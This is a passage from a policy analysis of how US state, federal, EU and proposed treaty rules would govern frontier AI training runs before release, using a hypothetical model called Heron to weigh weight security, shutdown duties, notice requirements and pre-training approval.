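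The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control. It had to write a safety protocol that explained how it would test the model, how the tests allowed for later enhancements, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer could not train, run, or even possess the model without following the protocol. It also had to publish the protocol, with secrets removed, and send it to the state's attorney general.

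Heron's developer would therefore have needed its security in place before the first checkpoint, and METR later recommended nearly the same thing. Under the bill, the company would also have had to assess whether Heron could cause a disaster before using it, even internally, for anything except training and testing. If the risk was unreasonable, it could not have used the model at all.

But the company didn't need anyone's permission to start. It decided for itself what security was reasonable, and in court, one factor was how its protocol compared with those of companies with similar models. Since no leading developer seems to claim RAND's fifth level of security, a company could have argued that the fourth or even the third was reasonable.

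Outsiders would have had some ways to check. From 2026, an independent auditor with access to the full protocol would have had to examine each developer every year. Annual audits are too infrequent to catch much during a 30-day run, though a bad report might change the next one. Firms that rent out large computing clusters would have had to ask whether a customer meant to train a covered model, so they would have known about a big run before it began. They would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's machines.

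Under SB 1047, the attorney general could seek a fine if a violation had caused harm or theft, or if it posed an imminent risk to the public. The limit was 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $30 million and $90 million for a run with $300 million of computation. Otherwise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the state could only ask a court to order the company to comply.

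Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. His first point is a fair criticism of any rule based on computation. His second is a weaker reply to the argument that rules applied after training come too late, because someone who steals a model can use it in any setting.

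Anthropic had lobbied that summer to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, the company wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's chief executive now wants the government to be able to block training runs, which goes further than the bill did.

A later analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a warning that precautions based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could make it impossible to prevent harm if AI abilities jump. This warning applies to every rule of this kind.

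### State laws that reach unreleased models

States have led AI regulation in the US so far (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). California, New York and Illinois (with SB 315) have all passed legislation on frontier models.

Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after his veto. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If Heron's base model took 9 × 10^25 operations and its reinforcement learning took 2 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would cover the model.

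California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or staff, and how they manage the risks of internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. The law therefore covers some dangers a model can pose before release, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model.

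However, the law doesn't set a minimum standard for security. Heron's makers must describe their security, but a truthful description of fairly weak security would be enough. They don't have to write a new description for each run or wait for anyone to read it. The fuller report on a particular model is due when the company makes the model available to others, so the company never has to write one for a model it keeps internal.

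The duty to comply could still turn a voluntary condition on training into a legal requirement. If Heron's makers wrote in their framework that they would reach a certain level of security before pretraining, breaking that promise would be illegal. But they may change the framework first, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They can also leave the stricter promise out of the framework. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

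SB 53 also has much weaker rules on reporting theft than the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a company to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about a theft of weights that made a disaster more likely. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a spy copied Heron in March and used it to kill someone in September, the company might have no duty to report the theft until September. This makes it harder for the state to learn how often thefts happen, and for hospitals and banks to prepare.

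New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives its aim as "to create more transparency", nearly the same wording as SB 53.

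The amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could treat a $1 million fine as a minor expense. The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, but it would also give a new, well-funded company with few customers lighter duties than an established one. The new company could be an easier target for thieves.

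### Notice to Brussels

The EU AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty before training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

The second condition is the useful one because it can require notice before training starts. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative American website, puts today's frontier models at about 10^27 operations. If Heron's 30-day run used that many at a steady speed, it would pass 10^25 after about seven hours, and a notice two weeks later would reach Brussels halfway through the run. But the company has to reserve the chips long beforehand, so it knows by then that Heron will qualify and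 should give notice at that point.

The Commission can't refuse permission when a company gives notice, though. It can demand information, test models and order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also order a recall, which was designed for products that a company can get back.

The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk and for the machines that hold it. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help developers comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to protect a model throughout its life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. They must name the attackers they mean to keep out, including insiders and outside criminals. They also agree to run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which they can define by training computation or stage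 of development.

Signatories can increase their security in stages as the model's abilities grow. This is reasonable for a first checkpoint, which can do very little. But if Heron's abilities rise faster than its makers can improve their security, no rule requires them to wait until the next stage of security is ready.

The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act itself excludes research and development on models before they reach the market. A company that planned to sell Heron in Europe would have to think about these duties early, but one that kept Heron for its own researchers in California could probably avoid them.

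### Federal orders and voluntary promises

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations, and describe how they protected the training process and the weights. The order didn't let the government stop a run, but officials could have learned that Heron was planned and asked about its security. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct.

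In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving the government a 30-day window to review powerful models before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but he put off signing it after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Neither version would have applied to Heron during training. Even the 90-day window would have been shorter than the roughly six months that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally.

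At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models before release "and, as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised not to develop a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they set themselves, and to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. These are some of the earliest industry-wide promises to cover the period before the weights exist, but "as appropriate" lets a company decide that a particular run doesn't need an assessment.

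The promises companies made at the Seoul summit mainly led to published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks that 12 companies published after the summit and observed that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. California's SB 53 is an example, so the vagueness of a promise made in Seoul can carry over into a legal duty.

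The White House accord of 29 September 2026 says less about the period before training. Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment "during training and deployment", have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* asks companies to make sure their models don't hack into other systems, but none of the four promises mentions protecting the weights from people.

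Monitoring during training might have shortened OpenAI's trouble in the summer, but it begins only after a run has started. It is also hard to say what would count as breaking the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

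### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed what such a law might contain. His first principle would require a company to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and again before using it internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, according to Mathur. A company could withhold sensitive parts from the public but would have to share them with evaluators or regulators.

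Under his second principle, the government or testers it licenses would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They would also try to steal the weights and the company's secret methods, or at least test the protections around them. This would fill a gap, since it isn't clear that anyone has asked the evaluators inside Anthropic to check its security. If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could block a release and could also stop training and internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

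The third principle, embedded evaluators, would make it easier to check compliance between formal tests. The evaluators could be officials or government-licensed private organisations, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The fourth principle is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which starts only after training.

Under the fifth principle, a qualified agency would decide what safety and security a company needs at each level of model capability. It could block the training or release of any model too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggests CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, for this role.

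He prefers this to a cap on computation, even though a cap is easier to apply before training, because an agency can count the chips for a planned run but can only forecast what the model will be able to do. If small test models suggested that Heron would cross the hacking threshold, the agency could refuse to let the run begin until the servers were secure. A cautious agency would then sometimes hold up a harmless model. If it waited to test a checkpoint instead, it would be in the position OpenAI was in with Astra, when the strictest safeguards were put in place after the weights existed. The outline could work either way, depending on what evidence the law lets the agency act on.

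Under Anthropic's earlier legislative draft, a confidential version of which Politico obtained in October, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Heron might meet that threshold if it can break into hospitals, but the agency would have to use a forecast to show this in time to stop the training run.

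Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft from Senate negotiators would have given companies a legal duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws. If its blocking power applied only to releases, it could remove California's rules on unreleased weights without replacing them. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules.

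### Regulators, incumbents and China

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a chilly reaction outside Anthropic. Some critics distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have a kill switch over it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's October draft gives grounds for this complaint because it would have made the Commerce Department in effect the only agency able to stop a model, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports. A careless agency, or one that favoured a particular company, could do a lot of damage with that power.

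An agency that approves training runs would also have to work quickly. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. They may share a base model, so this doesn't necessarily mean four large training runs, but an agency that took months over each decision would either stop the industry or start approving runs without reviewing them. Embedded evaluators might help, since they would already know the company when it requested approval.

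Hot Air argues that most qualified evaluators come from an AI safety movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so a law would put Anthropic's friends in charge of its rivals. Much of the piece is guesswork about motives, but the pool of qualified people really is small. But in November METR publicly doubted Anthropic's judgement about a threshold, which a captive auditor wouldn't do. Barring evaluators from accepting money from the companies they examine, or from those companies' investors, would address part of the problem.

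Le Pogam also thinks that rules written for companies with many lawyers let those companies shut out newcomers. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier developers. Hot Air points out that Anthropic's sample legislation set its threshold at 10^25 operations, about 1% of what the site says today's frontier models use. That would cover many companies far from the frontier. A higher threshold would exempt them but miss models that become dangerous through reinforcement learning that takes little compute. Requirements that rise with a model's measured or forecast ability would be fairer to small companies, though they cost more to apply.

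The hardest objection to delaying American training runs is that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Hot Air cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, which came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. If that is typical, a delay would mostly change who trains the most dangerous model first. But one index is weak evidence. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at four months, and Amodei's estimate is longer.

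This objection applies less to weight security than to a slowdown. A spy who steals Heron saves his government the cost of training it, so a rule that makes Heron harder to steal helps the US keep its lead. The rule slows American companies only while they build the defences. A critic who worries mainly about China therefore has a reason to support the security part of a training gate, even if he opposes the rest.

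Other critics, safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, argue that the proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, which improves the chances of some law, but they may still face a hostile White House.

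### Capping the size of training runs by treaty

A treaty could apply to Chinese developers too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that would make dangerous systems easier to build. People could keep using today's AI, but nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing one further.

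That is about a thousandth of the computation in a current frontier run, so nobody could legally train Heron. Of all the rules in the table, this one addresses the too-late objection most directly, because it prevents the weights from existing and doesn't rely on a forecast of what they could do. The limit on further training also covers reinforcement learning, which Pachocki's proposal does not.

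The draft would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. Anyone who wanted to break the limit sooner would need more chips, which inspectors could look for. But the inspectors would have to find clusters far smaller than a modern data centre, some of which would fit in an ordinary office. The draft is written for parties that don't trust each other, and verification is central to it.

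Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap over time, so the draft restricts research as well. Limits on research would be harder to check than the chips.

According to Hot Air, Chinese companies would never let Western auditors into their laboratories. Beijing accused critics of China of "fearmongering" after Amodei's September essay, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But they were reacting to a plan that also keeps American controls on chip exports, whereas MIRI's draft would bind both countries equally. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. A treaty that China complied with would address only the first of these reasons.
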